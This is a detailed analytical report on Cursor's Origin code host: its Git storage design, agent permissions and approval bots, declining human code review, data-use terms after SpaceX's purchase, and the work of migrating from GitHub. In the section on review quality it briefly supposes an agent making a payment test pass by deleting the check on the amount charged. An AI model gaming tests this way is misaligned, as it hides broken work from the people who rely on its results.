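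GitLab's proposal is the design that most closely resembles Continuity. It also keeps the authoritative copy in object storage, uses local disks as a cache and chooses servers by rendezvous hashing. GitLab wrote it after concluding that its existing replicated system was "a failed design". The proposal is dated 16 June 2026, about two months before Martí's post, so GitLab evidently reached the main ideas without seeing Cursor's detailed description.

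The two differ most in how they use Git. Continuity runs standard Git on an ordinary repository. GitLab wants to add a new storage format to Git itself, so that a long-running read can keep using one fixed version while other people push. GitLab's plan is more ambitious and will take longer. According to GitLab's *Next Gen Git*, the project aims to increase Git access a hundredfold, but in mid-June engineers were still setting up the first benchmarks with object storage.

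Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, designed its Artifacts service for huge numbers of small repositories. *Artifacts*, by Mulroy, Carey and Silverlock, introduced the service as a private beta, with a public beta planned for early May 2026. Each repository gets its own small program with a built-in database. Cloudflare wrote a new Git server of about 100 KB to run inside that program, and a separate object storage service holds snapshots.

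Artifacts stores Git objects in a database, as Pearce's failed experiment at Google did. But in Artifacts, each repository's database is part of the program that reads it, so looking up an object doesn't require a network request. Each repository's program has only about 128 MB of memory, so the server has to stream data instead of preparing a large packfile in memory. For large repositories, Cloudflare offers a tool that downloads the list of files first and their contents in the background. It works with any Git host, so Origin's customers could presumably use it too.

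Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, was the quickest to respond to Martí's post. He was frustrated with Shopify's internal Git system and, over a weekend, wrote walgit, an open-source server that combines a write-ahead log with compare-and-swap and needs no other data store. Open Source For You's *Shopify CEO Builds Open Source Git Server ‘walgit’ Over A Weekend* dates its release to 24 August 2026.

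Walgit has two features that Martí's post doesn't describe for Continuity. It can let developers download a large repository as prepared files directly from object storage, so the server doesn't have to build a packfile for each developer. It can also leave large file contents in object storage and read only the parts it needs, so a repository can be bigger than the server's disk.

| System | Authoritative copy | How it handles competing pushes | Status |
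|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Log in S3 | Compare-and-swap on the log's index | In use for Origin's beta |
| GitLab's proposal | Files in object storage | Only one server can create the next numbered version | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Artifacts | A database for each repository | One program handles each repository | Private beta at its announcement |
| Gitretriever | GitHub | Leaves all pushes to GitHub | In use at Datadog |
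| Walgit | Log in object storage | Compare-and-swap | Open source since August 2026 |

Storing packfiles in object storage also predates Cursor's system. Martí says Azure DevOps, another Microsoft code host, does this successfully and keeps the references in a relational database. Continuity differs mainly by putting the references in the log as well, which removes the database but sends every push through one index.

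In a note on Martí's post, an engineer who had helped build one of the older kinds of system described the design as "a great improvement". That opinion is informed, but it is based on the description rather than on a test of the service. Lütke's weekend project suggests that the basic design is fairly easy to copy. Running it reliably for thousands of companies is much harder, and walgit's release doesn't show that anyone else has done so.

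In Continuity, pushes to different branches share a single queue. GitHub plans to use a separate quorum for each reference, which would probably let those pushes avoid a shared queue. GitHub could then eventually handle more simultaneous pushes to a single repository than Origin, if agents work on separate branches and GitHub can replace its system while millions of people are using it.

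## What can AI agents do on Origin, and who checks their work?

AI agents can create repositories on Origin, push code and open pull requests, using the permissions of the person they work for. Cursor's documentation doesn't say whether they may merge their own work, though Origin lets some automated accounts merge. Teams can require approvals before a merge, but it is unclear whether every approval must come from a person. At one software company that adopted AI tools heavily, people reviewed a shrinking share of the code.

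### What agents can do

If the online shop's developer asks a cloud agent to raise the payment test's timeout, the agent can do everything from cloning the repository to opening the pull request. Cursor says the agent opens the pull request on GitHub if the shop's repository is synced from there. An agent can also start a new project by installing Origin's command-line tool, signing in, creating a repository and pushing the first commit.

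Agents can start work without a person present. Cursor's *Integrations* describes automations, which start a cloud agent on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a push to the main branch, a new pull request or new commits on an existing one. For example, the shop's team could have an agent update outdated libraries every Monday.

The command-line tool also lets an agent edit a pull request's description, request reviewers, answer comments and wait for test results. It includes a usage guide for agents. Customers can install a pointer to that guide in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which lets them use a competitor's agent on Origin.

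For larger jobs, Cursor offers Projects, a beta feature in which a coordinator agent plans the work and delegates it to potentially thousands of other agents. The coordinator can follow a user's pull requests or watch a Slack channel and assign an agent whenever someone reports a bug.

### Whose permissions an agent has

An agent has the same access to Origin as its user's account. For example, if a developer can read their company's payroll repository, so can an agent that only needs to change a test in another repository. Cursor's instructions for using agents on Origin don't describe a way to give an agent less access than its user has.

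Apps from other companies have only the access an administrator gives them, and each access token expires within 15 minutes. But Cursor uses a single permission for pushing code and merging pull requests, so a team that lets an app push branches also lets it merge, unless a branch rule prevents it.

Origin keeps some record of which bot did what. According to Cursor's *Origin API Changelog*, Cursor's own bots have service accounts, accounts for programs instead of people. When a personal bot acts on a user's behalf, Origin treats the user as the one who acted but can add the bot's name to the record.

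### Can an agent merge?

Cursor's list of what cloud agents can do on Origin ends with opening pull requests, and neither includes merging nor rules it out. The command-line tool's merge command uses the signed-in user's account, so an agent with access to that account could probably merge wherever the user could.

The evidence on service accounts is firmer. Cursor stopped them from turning on auto-merge, which merges a pull request once it meets the team's requirements, because Origin can't act as a service account at that later moment. In the changelog, Cursor tells developers to have the account merge directly once the pull request is ready, or to ask a person to turn on auto-merge. A program can therefore complete a merge by itself if the branch rules allow it.

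Those rules can require a minimum number of approvals, approval from the designated owners of the changed files, or between 1 and 50 approvals from a named group. They can also require passing tests and block direct pushes. The shop's team could require two approvals from its payments group before anything merges into the main branch.

The changelog says a user's approval counts only while that user has permission to review, but it doesn't say whether a service account's approval counts toward the general minimum. Requiring approvals from a group looks safer, because only its members' approvals count. But an agent with access to a member's account could still run the approve command, and Origin would presumably count that as the member's approval.

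An agent working for someone who is allowed to bypass a rule could presumably bypass it too, although in some repositories Cursor requires an explicit option in the merge command before anyone can do so. Running agents from accounts that have no exemptions would be prudent.

### An agent that approves pull requests

Cursor also offers an agent that assigns reviewers and, if the team allows it, approves low-risk pull requests on GitHub or Origin, according to the company's *PR Routing & Approval*. The agent might approve the ten-second timeout but leave a change to gift card payments for a person to review.

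The agent rates a pull request's risk and compares the rating with the highest level the team lets it approve. It also follows policy files stored beside the code. A policy in the payments folder, for example, takes priority over a general one. If it's unclear which policy is more specific, the agent follows the stricter one and avoids approving. A pull request can't loosen the policy used to review it, because the agent uses the version already on the target branch.

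A team can have the approval agent consider findings from Cursor's other review bots. The agent waits about eight minutes for them and doesn't approve if one is still running. But if a bot skipped the latest commit or never started on it, the agent decides without that bot's findings. For example, a team can set Bugbot, Cursor's general code reviewer, to review each pull request only once. If a coding agent pushed a commit with a new bug after that review, the approval agent would have to judge the commit without Bugbot's findings.

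By default, the agent's status check passes whenever its run finishes, even if the agent declined to approve the change. A branch rule that requires only this check would let the change through unless the team turns on the setting that makes the check fail. Any member can edit the agent's settings on Team plans, but only administrators can on Enterprise plans.

GitHub doesn't let the same account create and approve a pull request, but Origin might. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a customer complained that the approval agent couldn't approve minor documentation updates written by other Cursor automations. A reply explained that all Cursor automations share one GitHub account, so the rule stops them from approving each other's pull requests. This keeps a person involved, even if only to click a button. Cursor doesn't say whether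 one automation can approve another's work on Origin.

### Bugbot, Security Review and Rollouts

Bugbot comments on bugs, style and code quality. According to Cursor, it normally skips drafts, and a team can also request a review from a script.

In September Cursor added two more bots for Teams and Enterprise customers. Security Review looks for bugs an attacker could exploit and reports them in a single comment on the pull request. It follows user input through a program from where it enters. For example, if the shop's gift card page put a customer's text directly into a database command, an attacker could type a command that lists everyone's cards. The bot also looks for passwords left in the code, outside libraries with known flaws and ways to bypass a login. Customers can add their own rules, such as a list of tables that no web page may query.

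Rollouts checks a change after deployment. When someone opens a pull request, Rollouts posts a monitoring plan that lists the risks, the intended effect and the measurements it will use. The plan also lists where the team isn't collecting enough data to judge the change. The developer can edit the plan before Rollouts uses it.

Once the change is deployed, Rollouts compares the plan with the system's logs and performance data. It rates the change separately in each environment as healthy, a regression or inconclusive. The gift card button might work on the shop's internal test site but slow down checkout for real customers, who arrive in much larger numbers.

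If Rollouts finds a regression, it identifies the change that likely caused it and notifies that change's author. A team can also have it open a pull request that reverts the change, or ask a cloud agent for a fix. At launch, Rollouts didn't merge or roll back anything on its own, so a faulty change could stay live until someone acted. Cursor included free credits for the first ten days, enough for about 50 changes on a Teams plan. A developer whose agents opened twenty pull requests every morning would use up those credits in three days.

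Cursor's announcement doesn't say how many bugs these bots catch or miss, or how often they raise false alarms. It is also unclear how independent the checks are when one company supplies the agent that writes the code, the bots that review it and the agent that approves it. If they use similar models, they may overlook the same mistakes.

### What happened to the features promised in June

In June, Cursor promised to automate conflict resolution, test repair and the handling of review comments. By late November, its documentation described many tools that agents could use for these jobs, but not the automatic features.

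| Feature | What the documentation describes |
|---|---|
| Resolving merge conflicts | Origin shows conflicts so that the user can resolve them |
| Fixing failed tests | Commands that wait for test results and print the log of a failed job |
| Dealing with review comments | Commands that list comments, answer them and mark them resolved |
| Starting agents automatically | Automations on a schedule or after a push or pull request event |
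| Approving low-risk changes | The approval agent, on both Origin and GitHub |

The description of merge conflicts comes from the September edition of Cursor's help page, so Cursor may have added something since. Agents can resolve conflicts when asked. While Cursor's staff were building a marketplace feature, one of their cloud agents moved its work onto the latest main branch and resolved the conflicts.

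The shop's team could probably use an automation to build a version of test repair. A push to a pull request would start an agent, which would wait for the tests, read the log of any failure and push a fix. The team would have to write the agent's instructions, and would also need to limit its attempts because each fix is another push and could start the agent again.

Teams on GitHub can use most of the agent features Cursor has released without moving their code to Origin. Automations, the approval agent and Rollouts all work with GitHub, and the approval agent's trigger for stacked pull requests works only with GitHub.

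### How much work agents produce

Cursor said in September that cloud agents create more than 60% of the pull requests it merges internally, up from an earlier figure of about 35%. On GitHub, agents drafted a little over 40% of pull requests that month. Cursor's staff build these agents and have a strong incentive to use them, so other companies may not reach the same share. Cursor's figure also doesn't show how large the changes were or how carefully anyone reviewed them.

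Cursor's customer data are more mixed. In June, about a third of cloud agent conversations with a single request led to a pull request, and 67% of those were merged. Over four in five conversations with 12 or more requests led to a pull request, but only 59% of those were merged. Roughly 22% of single-request conversations and at least 47% of those with 12 or more therefore ended in a merged change. Continued guidance from a person seems to help, although people may also give up early on tasks that are going badly.

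Cursor also says heavy users of Projects merge six times as many pull requests. This may have more to do with who chooses Projects than with what it does, since people who already run several agents at once would probably merge more even without it. In Cursor's data, 87% of the most engaged users had started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25% of users between the median and the top tenth.

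This selection effect can be large. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters of AI tools at a mid-sized software company were already far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted the tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers used Cursor and later mostly Claude Code.

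To separate the tools' effect from existing differences, the study compares the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a 30% rise, while those colleagues' output rises 10%, the estimated effect is an increase of about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18).

Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. With strict controls for company-wide changes, the main estimate is that AI use raised pull requests by about 46%. About 12 percentage points of that came when developers first adopted the tools, and the rest came with continued use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and one alternative method showed no statistically significant effect. The company also did not limit AI spending,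 so its gains are probably near the upper end of what other companies could expect.

### Who reviewed the extra code

Pull requests at the company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only 50%, and software took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
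| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold, much more than their percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to 99. People still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before.

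The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were just as likely as others to get a human review, so the decline in human review affected both human-written and AI-written code. Once that review began, the AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to merge.

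Weaker evidence from other sources suggests that this company isn't unusual. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor developers who let agents commit code without a manual check rose from 10% to about 40% in a month. Someone may still have reviewed those commits in a pull request. Amplifying's *Autonomy* found a human reviewer on 56% of merged agent pull requests in public GitHub projects, but the sample had only 230 pull requests and Amplifying calls its index a preview.

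Less human review didn't produce an obvious rise in bad code. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, according to He and colleagues. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

However, reverts are a narrow measure of quality. An agent could make the shop's payment test pass by removing the part that checks the amount charged, and the change wouldn't be reverted if nobody noticed. If customers later complained, a developer might correct the mistake in a new pull request, which wouldn't count as a revert. Code that works but is hard to understand wouldn't show up until someone had to change it. The study found that bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, but it couldn't determine whether they fixed old bugs or new ones.

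More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Waiting for review, testing, or a shortage of ideas worth building could each explain part of that gap. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because one release can contain a single correction or a hundred new features, and a team that updates its website several times a day may never publish a numbered release.

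## Who controls code stored on Origin?

Customers keep ownership of the code they store on Origin, and Cursor's contracts forbid the company from training AI models on that code unless the customer explicitly agrees. In practice, most of what Cursor may do with the code depends on the repository owner's Privacy Mode setting. Cursor promises far less in its contracts about keeping the code safe while Origin is in beta.

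### What "on by default" means

On 18 August, the day after the launch, Constantin complained in The Next Web that Origin was on by default for paying customers and that Cursor had published no data terms for it. Constantin asked "who holds your code now, because Cursor has not said".

The default lets a paying customer open the Codebase page and start using Origin, but it doesn't copy any code there. According to Cursor's launch note, code arrives only when someone pushes it to a new repository or selects a GitHub repository to sync, and the customer can disconnect a synced repository at any time. If nobody at the online shop did either, Origin would hold none of the shop's code. Cursor's editor would still send pieces of that code to Cursor's servers whenever a developer used the AI features, as it did before Origin existed.

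The complaint about data terms was partly right. The 1 September edition of Cursor's *Terms of Service* covers software used to "build, deploy, host, and manage" projects. That edition was probably already in force at the launch, because ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, recorded no change to it between 14 August and 4 September. Customers therefore had general terms, but none written for a code host. By 26 August, Cursor's documentation also said, in a single sentence, that Origin follows the Privacy Mode of the team or individual who owns the repository.

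### What Privacy Mode allows

Privacy Mode is older than Origin. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* set out its effects in June, two months before the launch:

| | Privacy Mode on | Privacy Mode off |
|---|---|---|
| Training by Cursor | Not allowed | Allowed on codebase data, prompts and editing actions |
| Outside model providers | May not store the data or train on it, with some exceptions | May receive prompts and limited usage data when the customer selects their models |
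| Storage by Cursor | Temporary, encrypted copies of files | May store code to improve its features and train its models |

Accounts created before 15 October 2025 are exempt from sharing with model providers. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* quotes the 3 September edition, which had the same main training rules.

If the shop's team has Privacy Mode on, Cursor is not allowed to train on the payment test or anything else in the repository. If a developer owns the repository personally and has Privacy Mode off, the "codebase data" Cursor can train on seems broad enough to include all of it. The terms of service require explicit agreement before any training, so Cursor apparently treats having Privacy Mode off as that agreement, though a developer who has never looked at the setting might not think they agreed to anything.

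Users have reason to check whether Privacy Mode is on. In Cursor's *Privacy and data*, as of 23 November, one answer says it is on by default for all teams, while another mentions only Enterprise teams. Individuals get instructions for switching it on. According to Cursor's *Security* page in June, more than 50% of users had Privacy Mode on, which could leave many without it. Cursor also said then that it wouldn't immediately retrain existing models after a customer deleted their data, so switching Privacy Mode on late doesn't undo earlier training.

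Because the repository owner's Privacy Mode setting applies, a contributor's own setting may not protect the code they push. If a freelancer with Privacy Mode on contributes to a client's personal repository where it is off, Cursor could presumably train on the freelancer's code.

With Privacy Mode on, model providers keep no data, with some exceptions. A provider may store prompts that trigger its abuse detectors. Customers who use their own key for a provider's model are covered by that provider's terms instead. A few models are available only if the provider retains data, and these stay off until an administrator approves them.

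### Why teams on the legacy setting can't use Origin

The retention rule limits model providers more than it limits Cursor. In *Sharing code in new privacy mode*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer posted the company's explanation of its two privacy settings. It says Cursor never stored code under the legacy setting but may store some temporarily under the current one to make features work. Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from the UK government's environment department, describes this storage as encrypted and narrowly scoped.

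A code host has to store whole repositories for as long as the customer wants them, so the legacy setting can't work with Origin. A company that chose that setting to keep its code off Cursor's servers would have to give it up to use Origin, presumably for its editor users too.

Cursor changed its security page before Origin launched. In the older version, Cursor promised that it never kept code from Privacy Mode users. By 27 June, it instead promised not to train on their data and referred to technical controls and contracts with model providers. A code host can honor the newer promise, but there is no evidence that Cursor changed the page because of Origin.

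### What the contracts promise

Individuals and many teams use Cursor under its terms of service. Other business customers are covered by Cursor's *Master Services Agreement*, whose latest available version is dated 4 December. Both documents name Anysphere as the responsible company and ban training without explicit agreement, but they differ elsewhere.

| | Terms of Service | Master Services Agreement |
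|---|---|---|
| Changes to the terms | Take effect when Cursor posts them | At least 30 days' notice if Cursor judges the effect material, with an exception for legal requirements |
| Data after the contract ends | Cursor may delete it | Customer can download it for 30 days, then Cursor deletes it |
| Usual limit on liability | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

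The liability limits hardly matter for Origin at the moment, because under both contracts Cursor accepts no liability for beta services. It provides them for evaluation, "without any warranty, support, maintenance, or storage of any kind". This language is standard for a beta but awkward for a storage product. The shop's team would be unwise to make Origin the only place it stores its code on these terms.

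Both contracts leave backups to the customer, including backups of pull request discussions, which a clone doesn't copy.

Cursor's terms also prohibit customers from sending it data covered by certain special rules, including the payment card industry's security standard. If the shop's payment test contained real card numbers, pushing it to Origin would break the terms.

### Changes around the SpaceX purchase

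The largest recent change took effect on 13 August, the day before SpaceX completed the purchase. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Cursor replaced private arbitration with lawsuits in state or federal courts in two Texas counties. Customers must bring federal claims within one year and state claims within two, and they still can't join a class action.

ConductAtlas rates the change as neutral for users, and public courts have advantages over arbitration. But the deadlines could matter a lot in a dispute about training, which is hard to detect from outside. The deadlines run from the event itself, so if Cursor used the shop's code improperly and the shop found out 18 months later, its federal claims would already have expired, unless the law required a longer period.

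On 29 August Cursor removed two sentences on embeddings and metadata from its data-use page, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) for September. Embeddings are lists of numbers that let software search code by meaning. The June version of the page had disclosed that Cursor might store them, along with file names. Customers now have less information about what Cursor stores, though the removal doesn't show that its practice changed. Cursor also tells customers to read the retention policies of a list of AI companies. It added SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, to that list in July and Meta on 3 September.

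None of these changes weakens the ban on training. But the December agreement for business customers names SpaceXAI as an affiliate, which raises a new question about whether the ban covers it. SpaceXAI can enforce Anysphere's liability limits against customers but has no obligations to them. Anysphere promises not to let "any third party" train on customer data, and on an ordinary reading that includes SpaceXAI, which is a separate company and not a party to the contract. A cautious customer could ask Cursor to name SpaceXAI as a third party in the order form, which takes precedence if the documents conflict.

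SpaceX's staff could still see the code despite the ban on training, because the confidentiality clause lets Anysphere share it with affiliates' employees who need it to provide the service. The terms of service also let Cursor transfer its rights over customers' content to another company without telling the customers.

### Location, deletion and export

Cursor has made several statements about where it keeps data, but none is specific to Origin. According to its entry in Slack's *Data retention policy*, all production data is in Amazon data centres in the United States. Cursor's June security page listed most servers in the United States and some in Tokyo and London, with secondary systems run by Microsoft and Google. When Cursor demonstrated Origin that month, it measured how fast changes reached its servers worldwide, which suggests at least some working copies are outside the United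 States. A company that has to keep its code in one country would need Cursor to confirm in writing where Origin stores it.

The rules for deletion are also unclear. On its older security page, Cursor guaranteed complete removal within 30 days of account deletion. The newer page refers readers to a separate guide. Neither the terms nor the data-use page covers what happens when a customer deletes one repository, or how long Origin's storage log keeps old versions.

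If the shop's developer pushed a password by mistake and then rewrote the branch to remove it, the password could remain in the log, which Cursor can use to reconstruct earlier states of a repository. The developer should replace the password in any case, because someone may have cloned the repository before the branch was rewritten.

Enterprise customers can encrypt cloud agents' data with keys they control. Cursor's help page describes this option only for cloud agents, so it may not cover Origin repositories.

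A team that leaves Origin can clone its code, but its rights to export pull requests are less clear. In its agreement for business customers, Cursor promises a download of "reasonably accessible" data, which should include review comments, but the agreement doesn't specify a format or mention pull requests. A team could write a script to read its pull requests through Origin's API. The terms of service forbid customers to "extract data from the Service" but also advise them to keep copies, so Cursor is unlikely to object to a team saving its own discussions. If a repository is synced with GitHub, the discussions are already there.

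### Who decides within a company

Any team member can claim the company's codebase name, which can't be changed during the beta. If a junior developer at the shop entered "test-shop" while trying Origin, the whole team would have to keep that name. Administrators can still turn Origin off, and they control who creates team repositories, so claiming the name doesn't by itself let the developer upload the shop's code.

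A paid personal account is harder for the company to control. A developer could push the company's code to their own repository, where their Privacy Mode setting would apply instead of the company's. Personal GitHub accounts pose a similar risk.

Outsiders can claim names too. After the launch, one Cursor subscriber complained that someone else had already taken the name of the subscriber's GitHub organization, and predicted that people would subscribe to claim names and resell them. It is unclear whether the other person was a squatter or had their own claim to the name. Cursor's setup instructions don't mention checking names against GitHub.

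A stranger who takes an organization's name on Origin gets no access to that organization's code. The stranger could use the convincing address to invite people to a repository containing malicious code, but Origin has no public repositories, so victims would have to accept the invitation. The risk would grow if Cursor added public repositories before settling who owns which name.

### Distrust of the new owner

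Some developers admired Origin's design but said they wouldn't put code on a service owned by Elon Musk's company. Their objection is partly moral or political, which no data policy would resolve. It is also based on an incident in July, a month before the purchase closed.

A security researcher found that SpaceXAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, was uploading customers' entire repositories to the company's cloud storage. *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (Axios, 2026) reported that in one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Repositories often contain passwords and keys, so affected customers may have had to replace them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, cites a user who said that the tool uploaded their password database, documents and photos when they ran it in their home folder.

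SpaceXAI replied that it never kept code from customers with zero-retention agreements and had respected users' choices to disable uploads. For everyone else, retention had been on by default in the early beta. The company switched that default off and published the tool's source code, and Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. Axios noted that it was still unclear how many people were affected, whether anyone had looked at the data and how customers could verify the deletion.

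This is good evidence that SpaceXAI shipped a coding tool with careless defaults, but it isn't evidence about Origin, which a different team built at what was then a separate company. Their names are now easy to confuse. SpaceX renamed Cursor itself Grok Build on 30 November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Origin has become Grok Origin, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

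OpenAI's complaint concerns its own contracts rather than customers' code. On 28 August it announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the end date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also competes with SpaceX in AI coding. OpenAI later extended the deadline without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

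Other warnings are predictions. In *Warning*, Penn (2026) urged customers without an enterprise contract to request deletion of their data before the purchase closed. Penn, who is not a lawyer, had compared the two companies' policies and found that Cursor's gave these customers significantly stronger protection. The fear was reasonable, since SpaceX had told investors that data from Cursor could help it train models. But Cursor has so far kept its ban on training without consent, and nobody appears to have documented a breach.

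Cursor says on its help page that Privacy Mode works the same for Grok 4.5 as for any other model. It doesn't say whether Privacy Mode prevents xAI from training on data from Grok Bot, a separate assistant, only that the product has "its own data flows". A team that connects Grok Bot to its work shouldn't assume that its Origin setting applies there.

### What a move from GitHub would change

A team that syncs a GitHub repository to Origin has to trust Cursor as well as GitHub with its code. GitHub holds the original under its own terms, and Cursor holds a copy under the owner's Privacy Mode setting. Even if the team moves to Origin completely, GitHub keeps the old repository until someone deletes it.

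A team that moves from GitHub to Origin would still store its code with a company that has an interest in training on it, because Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Cursor both sell AI coding tools. For a team that already uses Cursor's editor, the larger change is that Cursor would hold much more of its code. The editor sends Cursor the files it needs for a task, whereas a hosted repository includes the whole history, with any passwords and abandoned projects that developers committed years ago.

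GitHub's rules for private repositories may differ from its rules for code that developers send to Copilot, so a team comparing the two hosts should check both. Cursor's Privacy Mode governs both code stored on Origin and code sent to its assistant. A developer who turned Privacy Mode off when Cursor was only an editor should check the setting before pushing a repository to Origin.

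## Can Origin draw teams away from GitHub?

Origin will probably attract new projects before established ones. A team can try it without leaving GitHub, but a complete move means replacing much of what the team has built around its code. Most of Cursor's agent features work with GitHub anyway. Cursor doesn't appear to have published any customer or repository numbers for Origin.

### The case for Origin

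Origin is easy to try. An administrator can sync one repository, and everyone who can read it on GitHub can then see it in Cursor. Constantin finds this the most interesting choice in Origin's design, because Cursor reuses GitHub's permissions and nobody has to switch hosts. If the trial goes badly, the team can disconnect the repository and carry on as before.

Origin also puts the editor, the agents and code review in one product. *Cursor Origin review*, by an engineer at Appwrite, which sells backend services to developers, calls this the best argument for Origin. An agent normally reaches GitHub through an app that someone has to install, authorize and maintain. With Origin, the online shop's developer can read the payment test, have an agent change it and review the result without that extra connection.

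GitHub's outages give teams a reason to consider other hosts. Waydev's *Cursor Just Rebuilt Git for the Agent Era* (2026) predicts that companies will spread their work over several hosts again. Waydev would benefit from that, because it sells analytics that work across hosts. It also warns that getting the editor, agents and host from one supplier is convenient but creates lock-in.

### Why GitHub is hard to leave

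ITPro's *Vibe coding startup Cursor just launched a GitHub alternative* describes GitHub's more than 180 million users as a significant hurdle for Cursor. They matter most for public projects, because someone who finds a bug in an open-source library can usually report it or propose a fix with an account they already have. Origin can't compete for these projects until it offers public repositories. It also has no free plan, so students and hobbyists are unlikely to know it before they join a company that has to choose a host.

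The product also feels unfinished. Appwrite's reviewer often needed Git, the command line or an agent for tasks that other hosts let users do on a web page, such as editing a file or deleting a branch. By default, the list of pull requests showed only the reviewer's own, so agents' pull requests were hidden until the reviewer changed the filter. That is an odd default for a service designed for agents. The review seems to date from before the October marketplace, so Cursor may have fixed some of these problems.

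### What one company would have to move

West helped two mid-sized projects change hosts and, in *How to Migrate Your Open-Source Project Away from GitHub*, calls moving the code "the easy part." Suppose the online shop has grown into a company with 200 developers, 120 repositories and 300 Actions workflow files, and it wants to move everything to Origin.

| To move | What Cursor documents | What the company still has to solve |
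|---|---|---|
| Code and history | Sync, then "Detach from GitHub" | Getting all developers to switch at once |
| Tests | Apps from seven CI companies | Workflow steps that need GitHub features |
| Branch rules | Import from GitHub, required tests and approvals, code owners | No rule type for a merge queue |
| Access control | Roles, groups, custom policies, lists of allowed network addresses | Matching GitHub teams to Cursor groups |
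| Integrations | 21 marketplace apps and an API | Adapting the company's own tools |
| Audit records | Event notices that another program can store | No audit log in the settings guide |
| Issues and releases | An app for Linear | No issue tracker or release pages |

The tests could easily take the most work. If 240 of the workflow files need ten minutes each and the other 60 need four hours each, converting them all would take 280 hours, or seven weeks for one engineer. The 60 difficult files account for 240 of those hours, so the company should look for them before it sets a date.

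Branch rules need careful checking because Origin has had faults in enforcing them. According to Cursor's changelog, Origin at first accepted and stored rules placed in the wrong kind of rule set but never applied them, so an administrator could have thought a branch was protected when it wasn't. Cursor fixed this around the start of October. Later in the autumn, it also stopped counting approvals from group members who could only read the repository. The company would be wise to test each imported rule with a change it should block.

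Access control is stronger. The company could restrict Origin to its own offices and servers by listing up to 1,000 network addresses or ranges. Requests from Cursor's services, presumably including its cloud agents, skip this check.

Cursor modelled the sign-in method for a company's own tools on GitHub's, so developers can probably keep much of their existing design. But Origin's interface keeps changing. The changelog lists about 30 breaking changes between late September and mid-November, more than four a week. Most are small, but someone has to read each one and check whether it affects the company.

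Other suppliers may depend on GitHub too. Appwrite's website hosting, for example, can publish a new version whenever someone pushes to a GitHub repository. This keeps working while the repository is synced to Origin, because pushes still go to GitHub, but it stops when the team detaches the repository from GitHub.

Audit records are the least certain part. An auditor might ask who approved each change to the payment code last year, and who gave a contractor access to the payroll repository. GitHub has an audit log for businesses that administrators can search, export or stream to another system. Cursor's guide to Origin's settings doesn't mention one. Waydev argues that Origin's storage log makes an audit trail possible because it keeps every push. That would help with the history of the code, but not with who granted access, since that isn't recorded as a push. A company switching to Origin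 could store Origin's notices of pushes, reviews and merges itself, and would have to export its old GitHub log before closing that account.

If a long GitHub outage takes an hour from each of the 200 developers, two outages waste more time than converting the tests would take. The other work would add to the time needed to move, perhaps bringing the total to several outages' worth. Moving would save the company outage time only if Origin fails less often than GitHub, which nobody can know yet because Origin is less than four months old.

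### Evidence of adoption

Cursor's launch note gives no figures for customers or repositories, and Cursor doesn't seem to have named a company that keeps its main code on Origin. In June, Cursor said a few partners were using the service but didn't identify them.

The 21 apps in the marketplace show that suppliers take Origin seriously, but they are weak evidence of customer interest, because a CI company can add support with little work and wants to be there if Origin succeeds.

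Cursor's announcement of the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building custom agents that it released on 20 October, is slightly discouraging for Origin. According to the announcement in Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026), these agents can respond to pull requests on the code hosts GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. Origin isn't listed, although the agents can also accept event notices from any service. If many large customers had moved to Origin by then, Cursor would probably have listed it first. But Origin may have been left out only because two teams were working to different schedules.

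Shopify is another weak sign. It seemed likely to adopt Origin because it was a Graphite customer, but its chief executive responded to Cursor's design by writing walgit.

Appwrite's review is the most useful account from someone who has tried Origin. It recommends the service now for individuals and small teams who already work mostly in Cursor and have little automation on GitHub. The reviewer wouldn't move an established team yet, and suggests that teams with a working GitHub setup sync only one active repository and that those relying heavily on GitHub's rules, issues or integrations wait. Appwrite sells tools that work with both hosts, so it has little reason to favor either.

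### Where projects leaving GitHub have gone

Several well-known open-source projects have left GitHub, mostly for hosts that use Forgejo, free software for running a code host. Codeberg, a nonprofit in Berlin, runs the largest of these hosts.

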